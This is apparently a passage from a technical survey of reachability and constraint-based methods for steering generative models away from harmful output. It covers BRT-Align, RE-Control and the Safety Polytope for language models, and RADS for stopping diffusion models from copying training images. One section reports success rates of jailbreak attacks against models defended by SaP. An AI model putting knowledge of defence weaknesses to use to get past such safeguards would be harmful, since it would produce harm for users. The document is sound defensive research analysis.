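The true tube is never larger than the other two sets, since the best interventions can't do worse than the current controller or than doing nothing. The set for the current controller can be larger or smaller than the set with no intervention, because a bad controller can make an otherwise harmless answer fail.

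The right response depends on which set an unfinished answer is in. If the answer will become unsafe without intervention, the controller should intervene. But if it is in the true tube, no intervention can make it safe, so the system should withhold it. The set for the current controller contains the answers that will become unsafe even with that controller's intervention. Its size measures how good the controller is, and it can shrink as the controller learns. Karnik and Kim's controller, designed to prevent memorised images, uses this set.

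The designer of a language model's controller chooses how it can intervene, whereas a car's controller is limited by physics. If the controller could completely overwrite the model's hidden state, it could keep almost any answer from becoming harmful, and the tube would contain little besides the failure set. Anyone claiming that a text is bound to become harmful therefore needs to state the limits on the controller's interventions.

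### Learning the forecast

Write V(t) for the lowest margin from step t to the end. The lowest margin occurs either now or later, so

V(t) = min(ℓ(t), V(t+1)),

and at the last step V is simply the margin. Working backwards through the example gives 0.1 at step four, then −0.2 at steps three, two and one.

For a controlled system, V(t+1) is the value after the best available action. Engineers traditionally compute V on a grid of all possible states, but the grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. According to Hsu's group, this limits the method to about five variables, whereas a hidden state in even a small language model contains more than a thousand, so a neural network has to learn V from examples instead. Engineers usually take one step of a run, compute min(ℓ(t), V(t+1)) using the network's current estimate of V(t+1), and train the network to output the result for V(t).

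The trouble is that a wrong estimate can confirm itself. Suppose a robot stands still for ever at a margin of 0.4, and the network starts with an estimate of −1. The update computes min(0.4, −1) = −1, so the estimate never changes, although the robot is perfectly safe. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the standard remedy, which mixes in some of the current margin:

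V(t) = (1 − γ)ℓ(t) + γ min(ℓ(t), V(t+1)).

With γ = 0.99, the robot's estimate moves from −1 to 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × (−1) = −0.986. Each update removes 1% of the remaining error, so the estimate approaches 0.4. The update is a contraction, meaning that repeating it brings any two estimates closer together, so they converge to a single answer. Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that the run continues. With probability 1 − γ, it stops immediately and only the current margin counts.

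A generated answer is finite, so once it is complete, we can work backwards from its last word without a discount. The discount still helps when a network learns many answers at once from its own imperfect estimates.

It also distorts the result. In the example with γ = 0.99, the value at step three is 0.01 × (−0.2) + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.2. At step two it is 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × (−0.2) = −0.195, and at step one it is 0.01 × 0.4 + 0.99 × (−0.195), or about −0.19.

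| Step | Margin | V without discount | V with γ = 0.99 | V with γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.195 | 0.05 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The controller gets a warning at the first step with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 0.5 it gets none until the text is in the failure set. For these margins, the first step counts as dangerous only if γ is at least 0.8.

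Any error from discounting makes the output look safer than it is. The current margin is never lower than the lowest margin still to come, so mixing it in can only raise the value. Even a perfectly learned discounted forecast can therefore miss a danger, although it won't give a false alarm. Hsu and colleagues found a discounted recursion that errs on the side of caution, but it is for tasks in which a robot must also reach a target, and they note that the safety-only version has no such guarantee. Designers can compensate by intervening at a threshold somewhat above zero, or by raising γ towards 1 during training. In *λ-Reachability*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99 in their baseline, the standard method.

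Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the distortion by going back to a discounted sum. Their score is zero at every safe state and negative at every unsafe one, so nothing can cancel a failure and the sum has the right sign for any γ. The four-step answer would score 0, 0, −0.2 and 0, giving −0.05 at the first step even with γ = 0.5. The drawback is that all safe runs score zero, however close they came to failure. A learned network would also have to distinguish zero from small negative numbers, since with γ = 0.99 the same failure 100 steps away contributes only −0.07. They tested the idea on a classic control problem, which is very different from a language model.

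### BRT-Align

Karnik and Bansal (2025) applied the recursion with γ = 0.99 to frozen language models in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*. Their system, BRT-Align, is as far as they know the first to use reachability analysis to keep a language model safe while it generates.

Their state is the hidden state of the latest token at layer 20. The model's full state also includes stored results for every earlier token and grows with the text, so a single layer's output is a convenient fixed-size summary. They also assume greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token. Each prompt then has exactly one continuation, so the forecast doesn't have to cover a range of possible futures. It would have to with random sampling, which chatbots commonly use.

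The margin is 0.5 minus the probability that the text so far is offensive, as estimated by a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets. To generate training data, each language model continued prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset with 14 categories of harm. The classifier scored the continuations, and a small network learned to predict V from the hidden states.

This network has two versions. The supervised version learns to predict the final margin from every token of the answer. In the four-step example, its target is 0.1 throughout, so it would treat the answer as safe. The reinforcement-learned version uses the discounted recursion, and its target at the first step is about −0.19. Its training starts from the finished weights of the supervised version and gradually increases the importance of tokens before the last over ten epochs (passes through the data).

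While the language model writes, a safety filter checks each hidden state z:

- If V(z) > α, the filter changes nothing.
- If V(z) ≤ α, the filter tries random perturbations of length at most R and adds the one that gives the highest V.

The threshold α was between 0 and 0.3, depending on the model. BRT-Align learns a value function from answers the model produced on its own. It has no trained actor and instead searches for the perturbation each time. The robot controllers in *When World Models Lie*, by contrast, learn a safety policy together with the value function.

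Karnik and Bansal define the tube as the set of states from which no allowed interventions can prevent a harmful completion, but their network estimates the set from which the model produces one without intervention. Their claim that a harmful completion is inevitable from a flagged state is therefore true only if the filter stays off. The estimated set is more useful for steering, since no perturbation could rescue a state in the true tube. The filter searches for a nearby hidden state from which the frozen model would continue safely without further intervention. This search could fail if an answer needs several coordinated interventions, although the filter can act again at the next token.

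The discount also limits how early a warning can come. Suppose the margin is 0.5, the highest possible, until a single word takes it to −0.5, the lowest. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0, an exact forecast first drops below zero 68 tokens before that word. If the word takes the margin only to −0.1, the warning comes just 18 tokens before it. Raising α to 0.3 extends that 18-token warning to 109 tokens, but the filter then also intervenes in more answers that would have stayed safe.

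### Other ways to judge a hidden state

Karnik and Bansal compared BRT-Align with two earlier methods that also steer frozen language models through their hidden states.

RE-Control is the older one. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, trained a small network to predict, from the hidden state, the reward that the finished answer would receive. At each token, their controller moves the last layer's hidden state a few small steps in the direction that raises this prediction. The aim is to maximise

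expected final reward − λ × (total squared size of the changes),

with a fixed weight λ. In practice they keep the changes small by limiting the number and size of the steps. This penalty protects fluency and sets no limit on harm. If a harmful answer has a high predicted reward, nothing in the method opposes it. There is also no threshold, so the controller edits every token.

The method worked well for general quality. Kong's group tested it with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, on a standard dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the reference answers 57.6% of the time without steering and 75.6% with it, while the total test time rose from 0.60 to 0.85 hours. A competing method that scores candidate tokens reached 74.6% but took 32 hours. *Pref-CTRL* (2026) keeps the same value network and editing procedure and adds training signals from pairs of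 preferred and rejected answers.

SaP, short for Safety Polytope, does use constraints. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, start from the CMDP and argue that its limits on cost should appear as flat boundaries in the space of hidden states. They first convert a hidden state into a list of features f with a small trained layer. The state counts as safe if

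φₖ · f ≤ ξₖ for every k,

where each φₖ is a learned direction and each ξₖ a learned limit. One such inequality cuts the space in two, and the region that satisfies all of them is a polytope, a shape with flat sides like a cut gem. Training needs only examples with the labels "safe" and "unsafe". Different sides nevertheless came to respond to different harms, such as kidnapping or sexual content. About 30 sides were enough, and many of the others stayed inactive.

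When a hidden state falls outside the polytope, SaP searches for the closest state inside it. The search takes a few steps and uses a Lagrange multiplier on a single hidden state at inference, whereas a CMDP would adjust the multiplier over many training runs. SaP trains no policy and doesn't model how the text will develop, but it can still act early if the hidden state already reveals a harmful request.

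Chen, As and Krause trained SaP on examples of the three most effective of nine ways to trick a model into harmful answers, then tested it against all nine.

| Model | Successful attacks without SaP | Successful attacks with SaP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.92% | 0.26% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.77% | 3.25% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.57% | 11.81% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, hardly changed. With Ministral-8B, however, SaP often produced incoherent text under attack, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect.

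In their comparison on Llama2-7B, an ordinary neural classifier identified unsafe inputs more accurately than the polytope (97.3% against 91.2%), but steering with the classifier gave a weaker defence. A safety critic used for steering needs more than accuracy on the states that occur naturally, because the controller moves the hidden state to places where the classifier had no training examples.

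### How the methods compare

Karnik and Bansal tested all the methods on five open models and three datasets: BeaverTails, RealToxicity (prompts that tend to elicit toxic text) and UltraSafety (3,000 prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). BRT-Align learned only from BeaverTails, so the other two datasets test whether it works on unfamiliar prompts. Each result is the average of five training runs.

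Each method was first used only as a monitor, to predict whether the finished answer would be offensive. The breakdown for Llama2-7b shows large differences.

| Monitor | Offensive answers flagged | Inoffensive answers left alone |
|---|---|---|
| SaP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |
| BRT-Align, supervised | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| BRT-Align, reinforcement-learned | 98.5% | 75.0% |

SaP flagged almost everything and RE-Control flagged almost nothing, so neither was useful as a monitor here. BRT-Align was much better and also had the highest F1 scores, which balance missed cases against false alarms, across the other models and datasets. But when offensive answers are rare, many of the flagged answers are false alarms. On BeaverTails, 14% of Llama2-7b's answers were offensive. If the rates in the table hold there, the reinforcement-learned monitor would flag about 139 of the 141 offensive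 answers in every 1,000, along with 215 inoffensive ones.

Some of these false alarms may be correct warnings. The test scores an answer by its final margin, so it would count the four-step answer as safe and a warning about it as a false alarm. The final margin is also the supervised version's training target, which gives that version an advantage in the test.

The reinforcement-learned version gave its first warning earlier, on average between tokens 7 and 12 depending on the model, compared with tokens 10 to 29 for the supervised version. The gap was largest on gpt-oss-20b, where the averages were 12.3 and 28.9. Karnik and Bansal put the average advance notice at 7 to 10 tokens, but these figures are positions in the text and don't give the distance to the offensive word. False alarms also have to be considered, because a monitor that flags every answer at its first token would score best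 on earliness.

They then switched on steering for the prompts that had produced offensive answers. The safety rate is the share of these answers that became inoffensive, according to the same classifier that supplied the margins for training.

| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align, supervised | BRT-Align, reinforcement-learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 11.7% | 33.4% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
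| Llama2-7b | 19.0% | 48.4% | 70.6% | 73.1% |
| Ministral-8B | 21.6% | 38.0% | 66.5% | 69.4% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.9% | 16.9% | 28.6% | 54.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40.3% | 40.4% | 61.0% | 67.4% |

The recursion made a clear difference on Falcon-7B and perhaps on gpt-oss-20b. On the other three models, the gap between the two versions of BRT-Align was no larger than the variation between training runs.

In the next table, coherence is the similarity between the prompt and the answer, and diversity falls when an answer repeats itself. The BRT-Align columns are for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

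| Model | Coherence, RE-Control | Coherence, BRT-Align | Diversity, RE-Control | Diversity, BRT-Align | Seconds, RE-Control | Seconds, BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Llama2-7b | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 5.8 | 0.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 11.7 | 2.4 |

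BRT-Align was the fastest method because it needs no gradients, although SaP came close on gpt-oss-20b at 2.7 seconds. The comparison doesn't include times for the unsteered models, so it doesn't show how much each method slows generation.

Steering made the output of every model less coherent. Some of this is harmless, since a good reply to an offensive prompt may change the subject, but some of the published examples are nonsense. A steered answer from Llama2-7b asks how the reader would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". Asked whether the Holocaust was a myth, Qwen2-1.5B claimed that it was when unsteered, and when steered wrote that the Holocaust really happened, but in sentences that barely make sense. An offensive-language classifier gives garbled text the top score as long as it contains no insults.

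The gains are smaller across all prompts because most answers were inoffensive even without steering. The share of offensive answers fell from 9.9% to 4.1% on Llama2-7b and from 8.0% to 3.2% on Qwen2-1.5B, but only from 1.9% to 1.7% on gpt-oss-20b. The gpt-oss-20b result is odd because if steering repairs 67% of the model's offensive answers, about 0.6% should remain, and differences between the datasets can't explain the gap. Perhaps steering after a false alarm made some inoffensive answers offensive, though the figures for all prompts come from a single training run.

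RE-Control's failure as a monitor must come from its training, because it and the supervised version were meant to predict the same quantity. Karnik and Bansal used the final margin as RE-Control's reward, and greedy decoding allows only one future, so the expected final reward is just the final margin. Yet the supervised version flagged 96% of the offensive answers and RE-Control flagged none. The supervised version is trained on the final margin at every token, whereas RE-Control learns each value from its own estimate at the next token. Chen, Li and colleagues warn that this kind of learning passes information back only one step per update and can spread errors along the way. BRT-Align's recursion has the same weakness, but its training started from the supervised network. The experiment therefore shows that the recursion can refine a good forecast, but not whether it could learn one from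 scratch.

Chen, Li and colleagues address this problem with a method that looks ahead a random number of steps (100 on average in their main setting), takes the worst margin that actually occurred, and uses the network's estimate only some of the time. On simulated and real humanoid robots, it located the boundary of the safe region more accurately than one-step learning did. Nobody seems to have tried it on a language model.

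SaP's poor results are weaker evidence about polytopes. Karnik and Bansal tuned BRT-Align and RE-Control for safety, coherence and diversity, but ran SaP with its default settings, which its designers had chosen for resisting attacks. They tuned both methods on the BeaverTails test set, so the results on that dataset are also somewhat inflated.

BRT-Align's interventions can also be large. Its filter picks the perturbation with the highest predicted value within the radius R, whereas SaP looks for the smallest change that restores safety. For Llama2-7b, R was 120, and the longest hidden state at layer 20 had a length of 3,024. For Qwen2-1.5B, R was 100, and no hidden state was longer than 80, so a perturbation could be larger than the state it was meant to correct. If the random samples are spread evenly, almost all of them have a length close to R, because nearly all the volume of a 1,536-dimensional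 ball is near its surface. Such large perturbations may explain some of the nonsense.

Length is also a poor measure of how much an intervention changes the text. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that two changes of equal length can have very different effects on next-token probabilities. Their method therefore penalises the estimated effect on those probabilities, and it produced the answers with the highest average reward in six of seven tests. Like RE-Control, it uses a fixed penalty and sets no limit on harm. *BarrierSteer* (2026) is closer to SaP. It learns constraints on the hidden state, intervenes only when the state violates one, and looks for the smallest correction that moves the state back towards the safe region. The correction accounts for how the hidden state has moved since the previous token, but it does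 not forecast the rest of the answer.

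## How is a constrained controller trained for an image model, and what did it achieve?

BRT-Align learns to forecast harm, but it has to search for a new intervention whenever it predicts harm. A controller can also learn the interventions themselves. Karnik and colleagues trained one for Stable Diffusion to prevent memorisation, the near-copying of training images. They published their method, Reachability-Aware Diffusion Steering (RADS), in March 2026 and later revised it.

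### Why image models copy

An image model normally produces different pictures from the same prompt if the starting noise is different. For some prompts it produces almost the same picture every time, because it has memorised an image from its training data. Reproducing that image can infringe copyright or expose a private photograph. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, blocked prompts containing "Afghan" to stop its model from reproducing a famous copyrighted portrait of an Afghan girl. But *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) points out that banning the word does not prevent the model from recreating the portrait.

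Duplicates in the training data and very specific captions are among the causes of memorization. Jain, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) note in *Classifier-Free Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* that Stable Diffusion v2.1 still copies training images although its developers had removed duplicates.

Researchers usually measure copying with SSCD, a network that compares two images and tolerates changes such as a colour shift. *MemBench* (Hong, Oh and Sung, 2024) counts an image as memorised if its SSCD score against any training image exceeds a chosen threshold. A score above 0.5 suggests a copy. *Exploring Local Memorization in Diffusion Models via Bright Ending Attention* (2024) distinguishes copying a whole training image from copying part of one. A score that compares whole images may miss a copied detail.

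Most experiments use 500 prompts that Ryan Webster published in 2023. All of them make version 1 of Stable Diffusion copy from its training images. For some prompts, the model reproduces the image that had the prompt as its caption. For others, it reproduces an image with a different caption, or only the layout of a training image in new colours.

### Earlier remedies

Much of this work relies on the guidance norm, the length of the difference between the model's predictions with the prompt and with an empty prompt. A prompt that steers every starting noise towards the same picture has to change the predictions a lot, so its norm is large. Wen's group found that the norm at the first denoising step of a single image separates memorised from ordinary prompts with an AUC of 0.960. The AUC is the probability that a random memorised prompt has a larger norm than a random ordinary one, so guessing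 would give 0.5.

Their method adjusts the prompt embedding once, before generation starts. An optimiser takes up to ten small steps to reduce the norm, stopping early if the norm reaches a target. A lower target prevents more copying but moves the embedding further from what the user meant.

Jain and colleagues delay guidance instead. They describe an attraction basin, a region of latents from which guided generation almost always ends in a near-copy. In reachability terms, the basin is the set of states that lead to failure when no controller intervenes. In one example, switching guidance on at or before timestep 779 (timesteps count down to zero) gave the memorised image, while switching it on one denoising step later, at 759, gave a new one. The right moment varies with the prompt and the starting noise, so their method tracks the norm and starts guidance after its first dip. If the dip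 comes late, few guided steps remain and image quality drops.

Two other groups intervened inside the network in 2024. Ren and colleagues weakened the influence of "trigger tokens", parts of a memorised prompt that the network gives unusual weight. Hintersdorf and colleagues located the neurons responsible for a memorised image and disabled them.

All four methods follow rules that their designers wrote by hand. RADS learns its rule by trial and error.

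### The state and the action

In RADS, the state consists of the current latent and the number of steps left, and the critics also receive the caption embedding. The action is a list of 64 numbers between −1 and 1.

In Stable Diffusion v1.4, a caption embedding has 77 positions with 768 numbers each. That makes 59,136 numbers, too many for a small controller to adjust one by one. Karnik and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the embedding to 64 numbers and a decoder restores it. The VAE learned from a large collection of web captions, mixed with the 430 captions that they also used to train the controller. At every denoising step, the model receives

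steered embedding = decoder(encoder(caption embedding) + action).

The action applies only to that step, so the controller can intervene strongly in early steps and rely on the original prompt in later ones, or do the reverse.

Changing the latent would be more direct, but its effect was abrupt in the noise test on ten memorised prompts. Noise with 10% of the latent's length left the copying score almost unchanged at 0.89, while noise with 25% cut it to 0.30. Noise in the embedding acted more gradually, with copying scores of 0.80, 0.63, 0.47 and 0.31 at relative sizes of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4. Gradual effects probably make learning easier, because a slightly better action then gives a slightly better result.

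### The margin

RADS needs a margin function that can score an unfinished image, and SSCD is unsuitable because it compares finished pictures. Karnik and colleagues use the guidance norm instead:

margin = −tanh(0.1 × (guidance norm − 9)).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. The boundary of the failure set is at a norm of 9. A norm of 5 gives −tanh(−0.4) = 0.38, which is safe, and a norm of 12 gives −tanh(0.3) = −0.29, which is in the failure set.

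They chose this threshold by comparing norms for memorised and other samples at the last denoising step, where it classified 89.5% of the samples correctly. The failure set consists of states with a high norm, which is a good but imperfect sign of copying.

The norm is a much weaker warning sign early on. The table shows the average norm for memorised prompts and for other prompts from Webster's collection, with the margin each average would give.

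| Denoising step | Norm, memorised | Norm, other | Margin, memorised | Margin, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.38 | 2.56 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| 11 | 6.01 | 4.53 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| 21 | 8.53 | 5.33 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| 31 | 10.18 | 5.96 | −0.12 | 0.29 |
| 41 | 11.98 | 6.44 | −0.29 | 0.25 |
| 50 | 18.86 | 6.48 | −0.76 | 0.25 |

The average memorised prompt looks safe for the first 20 steps, so RADS forecasts the lowest margin still to come. If a run followed the average margins for memorised prompts, the discounted safety recursion would give about −0.45 at the first step, when the current margin is still 0.51.

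In this comparison the norm had an AUC of 0.69 at the first step and 0.92 at the last. The first figure is far below the 0.96 that Wen and colleagues reported, probably because they compared memorised prompts with ordinary captions and random strings, which are easier to distinguish from memorised prompts.

For Stable Diffusion v2.1, a threshold of about 8.45 separated the two groups best, but Karnik and colleagues set it at 11 because this made training more stable and steering more effective. Since the threshold is partly a training setting, users can't treat it as a stated limit on how much copying the system permits.

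### Training the controller

Training repeats a cycle:

1. The program picks a training prompt and random starting noise, and the encoder compresses the caption.
2. At each of 50 steps, the actor draws an action, the decoder produces the steered embedding, and the frozen model removes some noise. The program records the margin.
3. After the last step, the program decodes the image and measures its CLIP similarity to the original caption. This is the only reward.
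4. The program adds all 50 steps to a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and the networks learn from random samples of it.

Two kinds of critic learn from these samples. The task critic predicts the CLIP similarity of the finished image. Training uses the lower estimate from two copies of this critic because a single critic tends to overestimate. The safety critic predicts the lowest future margin if the controller takes a given action now and then follows its current policy.

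The actor learns to maximise the average of

Q_task + α × randomness + λ × (Q_safe − δ),

where Q_task and Q_safe are the two forecasts, α sets how much the algorithm rewards random actions, and δ is the required margin, here zero. The multiplier λ follows the dual update with the sign reversed, because a high margin is good whereas a high cost is bad:

λ ← max(0, λ − η × (average Q_safe − δ)).

Suppose one action has a forecast CLIP similarity of 0.31 and a forecast margin of −0.3, and another has a similarity of 0.29 and a margin of 0.1. The first scores higher as long as λ is below 0.05. If the average forecast margin is negative, λ rises, and eventually the actor chooses the second action. A small λ can change the choice because CLIP similarities differ so little from image to image.

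Every five epochs, the researchers tested the controller and tracked which version had the highest sum of final CLIP reward and final margin. Choosing a controller by this sum effectively applies a penalty with a fixed weight of 1 on the margin, so the version with the highest sum can be chosen even if its average margin violates the constraint.

After training, only the VAE and the actor run, without the safety critic. The actor shifts the embedding at every step for every prompt, even when the prompt isn't risky.

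### Why an average margin does not protect each image

Taking the lowest margin in a run stops safe steps from offsetting an unsafe one. But the constraint averages the forecasts of this margin over the states in the replay buffer, so safe images can still offset copied ones. For example, if 75% of the forecasts are 0.3 and 25% are −0.8, the average is 0.225 − 0.2 = 0.025. The constraint holds and λ falls, although a quarter of the runs are forecast to fail.

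Mild failures can be even more common. If safe runs have a margin of 0.25 and failed runs have a margin of −0.05 (a norm of 9.5), the average stays above zero until five in six runs fail. An average of signed margins therefore doesn't usefully limit the share of copied images, whereas a CMDP with a cost of 1 for each copy and 0 for any other image would at least do that.

The average also covers every denoising step, includes states that earlier versions of the controller produced, and consists of forecasts, which may be wrong. Karnik and colleagues tested whether the safety critic gave lower values to states from unsteered runs that ended in copies. The critic ranked states better than the current norm did, with an AUC of 0.858 against 0.668 at step 10. The sign of its forecast was less informative. Among states from runs that ended in copies, the forecast was zero or higher for 99.8% at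 step 1, 65.5% at step 5 and 48.0% at step 10.

These forecasts may be correct, since they are conditional on the trained actor taking over, and the actor may still correct the image. To check, the researchers would have to steer those same runs to the end and count the copies. Until then, the critic seems poorly suited to a safety filter that intervenes only when the forecast is negative, because such a filter would almost never act at the first step.

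The researchers themselves say that their constraint gives no guarantee for an individual prompt. The case for RADS therefore rests on its test results.

### Results on the main set

The main test used Stable Diffusion v1.4, all 500 Webster prompts, ten starting noises per prompt and five separately trained controllers. In the table, the copying score is the SSCD similarity between the generated image and the memorised one. FID measures how much the statistics of the generated images differ from those of real photographs in COCO, a standard image collection, so lower is better.

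| Method | Copying score | FID | CLIP similarity | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.636 | 42.1 | 0.313 | 2.30 |
| Adjusted embedding (Wen) | 0.419 | 31.8 | 0.306 | 2.90 |
| Weakened trigger tokens (Ren) | 0.378 | 32.8 | 0.294 | 2.75 |
| Disabled neurons (Hintersdorf) | 0.415 | 32.5 | 0.312 | 104.09 |
| Delayed guidance (Jain) | 0.182 | 64.0 | 0.227 | 2.23 |
| RADS | 0.230 | 31.6 | 0.291 | 2.93 |

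RADS reduced copying far more than the three other methods that preserved image quality. Delayed guidance reduced it even more but often produced unrecognisable images. Without guidance in the early steps, the starting noise largely determines the picture, so different prompts with the same noise gave similar images. RADS was also more consistent than the other methods on prompts for which copying was hard to prevent. For a headline about a sequel to the film *Dredd*, adjusting the embedding prevented copying with only some starting noises, while RADS prevented it in all the published examples.

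The copying score is a fairly independent test because RADS trained on the guidance norm, not on SSCD. BRT-Align, by contrast, used the same classifier for training and testing.

But the researchers could compute the copying score only for the 430 prompts whose original images are publicly available, and they trained the controller on those same prompts. The fall from 0.636 to 0.230 was therefore measured entirely on training prompts, while none of the rival methods had trained on them. The table also shows each method at a single setting. The adjusted embedding has a target that its user can lower, but the comparison doesn't show how much quality it would lose by matching the copying score of RADS.

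The improvement in FID from 42.1 to 31.6 is weak evidence of better images. Many Webster prompts are film headlines or carpet product names, and even perfect pictures of these wouldn't resemble COCO photographs. Three quite different rival methods also improved FID by about ten points, which suggests that much of the gain comes from greater variety once the model stops repeating the same pictures.

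### Results on unfamiliar prompts

No original images are available for the 70 Webster prompts held out of training, so Karnik and colleagues measured how similar the images generated from the same prompt are to each other when the starting noise changes. RADS reduced this similarity from 0.573 to 0.136, while the adjusted embedding reduced it to 0.269.

MemBench is a much larger test, with 3,000 prompts for Stable Diffusion v1. Hong and colleagues found these prompts without access to the training data. Their program started from a sentence, masked one word at a time and used a language model to propose replacements, favouring those that raised the guidance norm at the first denoising step. They then used reverse image search to find the original images on the web and checked the matches by hand.

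RADS was not trained on the MemBench prompts, but the search that found them selected for a high norm, the same warning sign that RADS learned to suppress. Memorised prompts with a low norm are therefore likely to be rare in MemBench, so the test provides little evidence of how RADS handles them. Some MemBench prompts may also trigger the same images as the training prompts, since both sets target the same family of models.

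| Method | Copying score | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.503 | 22.0 | 0.301 |
| Adjusted embedding | 0.209 | 18.8 | 0.300 |
| Weakened trigger tokens | 0.218 | 20.1 | 0.294 |
| Delayed guidance | 0.178 | 38.6 | 0.252 |
| RADS | 0.145 | 26.8 | 0.254 |

RADS had the lowest copying score, so its ability to prevent copying extends beyond the training prompts. Its side effects were larger than on the main set. CLIP similarity fell to about the level of delayed guidance, and FID was worse than with no mitigation.

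Karnik and colleagues plausibly argue that some loss of CLIP similarity is inevitable when copying is removed, because a copied training image fits its own caption unusually well. But this can explain only a small part of the loss with RADS, since the adjusted embedding removed most of the copying on MemBench and left CLIP similarity almost unchanged.

Whether the extra reduction in copying is worth this drawback depends on the worst cases, which an average does not show. The published standard deviation is 0.044 for RADS and 0.149 for the adjusted embedding. If these figures describe the spread across images, Cantelli's inequality, a general statistical bound, implies that at most 1.5% of RADS images score above 0.5, compared with at most 21% for the adjusted embedding. The true shares may be much lower, but a company that fears lawsuits over individual pictures could reasonably prefer RADS.

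CLIP similarity fell by 0.022 on the main set, 0.044 on the held-out Webster prompts and 0.047 on MemBench. So the controller learned to avoid copying in general, but to preserve a prompt's meaning mainly for the prompts it was trained on. For example, given a held-out prompt about a mother's influence on her young hippo, the unsteered model copies a training image that fits the caption. With RADS the copy disappears, but some of the new images show human mothers and the hippo is sometimes missing. The researchers suspect that the controller fails to separate the words that trigger a copy from the subject of the picture, and they propose training on more memorised prompts mixed with ordinary ones.

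Steering degraded the images for ordinary prompts much less. On 1,000 COCO captions, CLIP similarity fell slightly, and FID was 5.26, against 5.45 without steering. An operator could reduce the loss further by running Wen and colleagues' first-step detector and switching the controller on only for suspicious prompts, though the detector would miss some memorised ones.

### Other image models

Karnik and colleagues repeated the main test with a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step (DDPM), and with Realistic Vision, a model for photorealistic images. They also trained new controllers for two larger models.

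| Model | Copying score, unsteered | Copying score, RADS | CLIP, unsteered | CLIP, RADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, DDPM | 0.633 | 0.221 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Realistic Vision | 0.584 | 0.199 | 0.318 | 0.284 |
| Stable Diffusion v2.1 | 0.358 | 0.205 | 0.313 | 0.271 |
| SDXL, fine-tuned to copy | 0.488 | 0.356 | 0.307 | 0.294 |

RADS consistently reduced copying, but its images matched the prompt somewhat less closely. Its image quality compared less favourably on Realistic Vision, where it had an FID of 33.0 and the adjusted embedding had 28.2 (lower is better).

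The SDXL result is the weakest. There is no large set of verified memorised prompts for this model, so the researchers first fine-tuned it to copy 51 images, then froze it and trained a single controller on the same 51 prompts. This shows that the method can run on a larger model with two text encoders, but not that RADS prevents the copying SDXL learned in its original training. All these models use classifier-free guidance, without which there would be no guidance norm to train on.

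Two newer papers, *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026) and *Broken Memories* (2026), propose ways to detect and prevent copying. *Broken Memories* includes tests on the same 500 Webster prompts. Neither paper's method was among the four in the RADS comparison, so it is unclear whether RADS still prevents the most copying.

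### What the ablations tell us about the constraint

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Karnik and colleagues ran several ablations on the Webster prompts.

| Variant | Copying score | FID | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.636 | 42.1 | 0.313 |
| VAE alone, no steering | 0.572 | 38.1 | 0.305 |
| No constraint | 0.500 | 36.4 | 0.300 |
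| Gradient of a safety forecast, no actor | 0.389 | 38.6 | 0.290 |
| Discounted sum of margins | 0.182 | 41.8 | 0.240 |
| Full RADS | 0.230 | 31.6 | 0.291 |

The unconstrained variant adds an actor to the VAE and trains it on the CLIP reward alone. This variant copies less than the VAE by itself, perhaps because any change to the embedding disturbs a memorised association. Together, the VAE and this actor account for about a third of the total fall in the copying score. The score falls the rest of the way only when the actor also learns from the safety critic.

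The gradient variant uses no actor and instead nudges the latent at each step in the direction that raises a learned safety forecast. The strength of the nudge was hard to set. In a smaller test, a strength of 500 gave a copying score of 0.33, while 1,000 gave 0.20 but raised FID to 81. Random noise in the latent had a similarly abrupt effect, and both results support the decision to steer through the caption.

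The next variant keeps the whole system but trains the safety critic on a discounted sum of margins, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, rather than on the lowest margin. It copied less than full RADS, but its images had more artefacts and fitted the prompts worse, and training was unstable. The researchers take this as support for using the lowest margin, but the safety term may instead have had far too much weight relative to the CLIP reward. Over 50 steps with γ = 0.99, a discounted sum of margins can reach almost 40, whereas the lowest margin can never exceed 1, and the researchers kept all other settings the same. Too much weight on safety would be expected to reduce copying and make the images worse.

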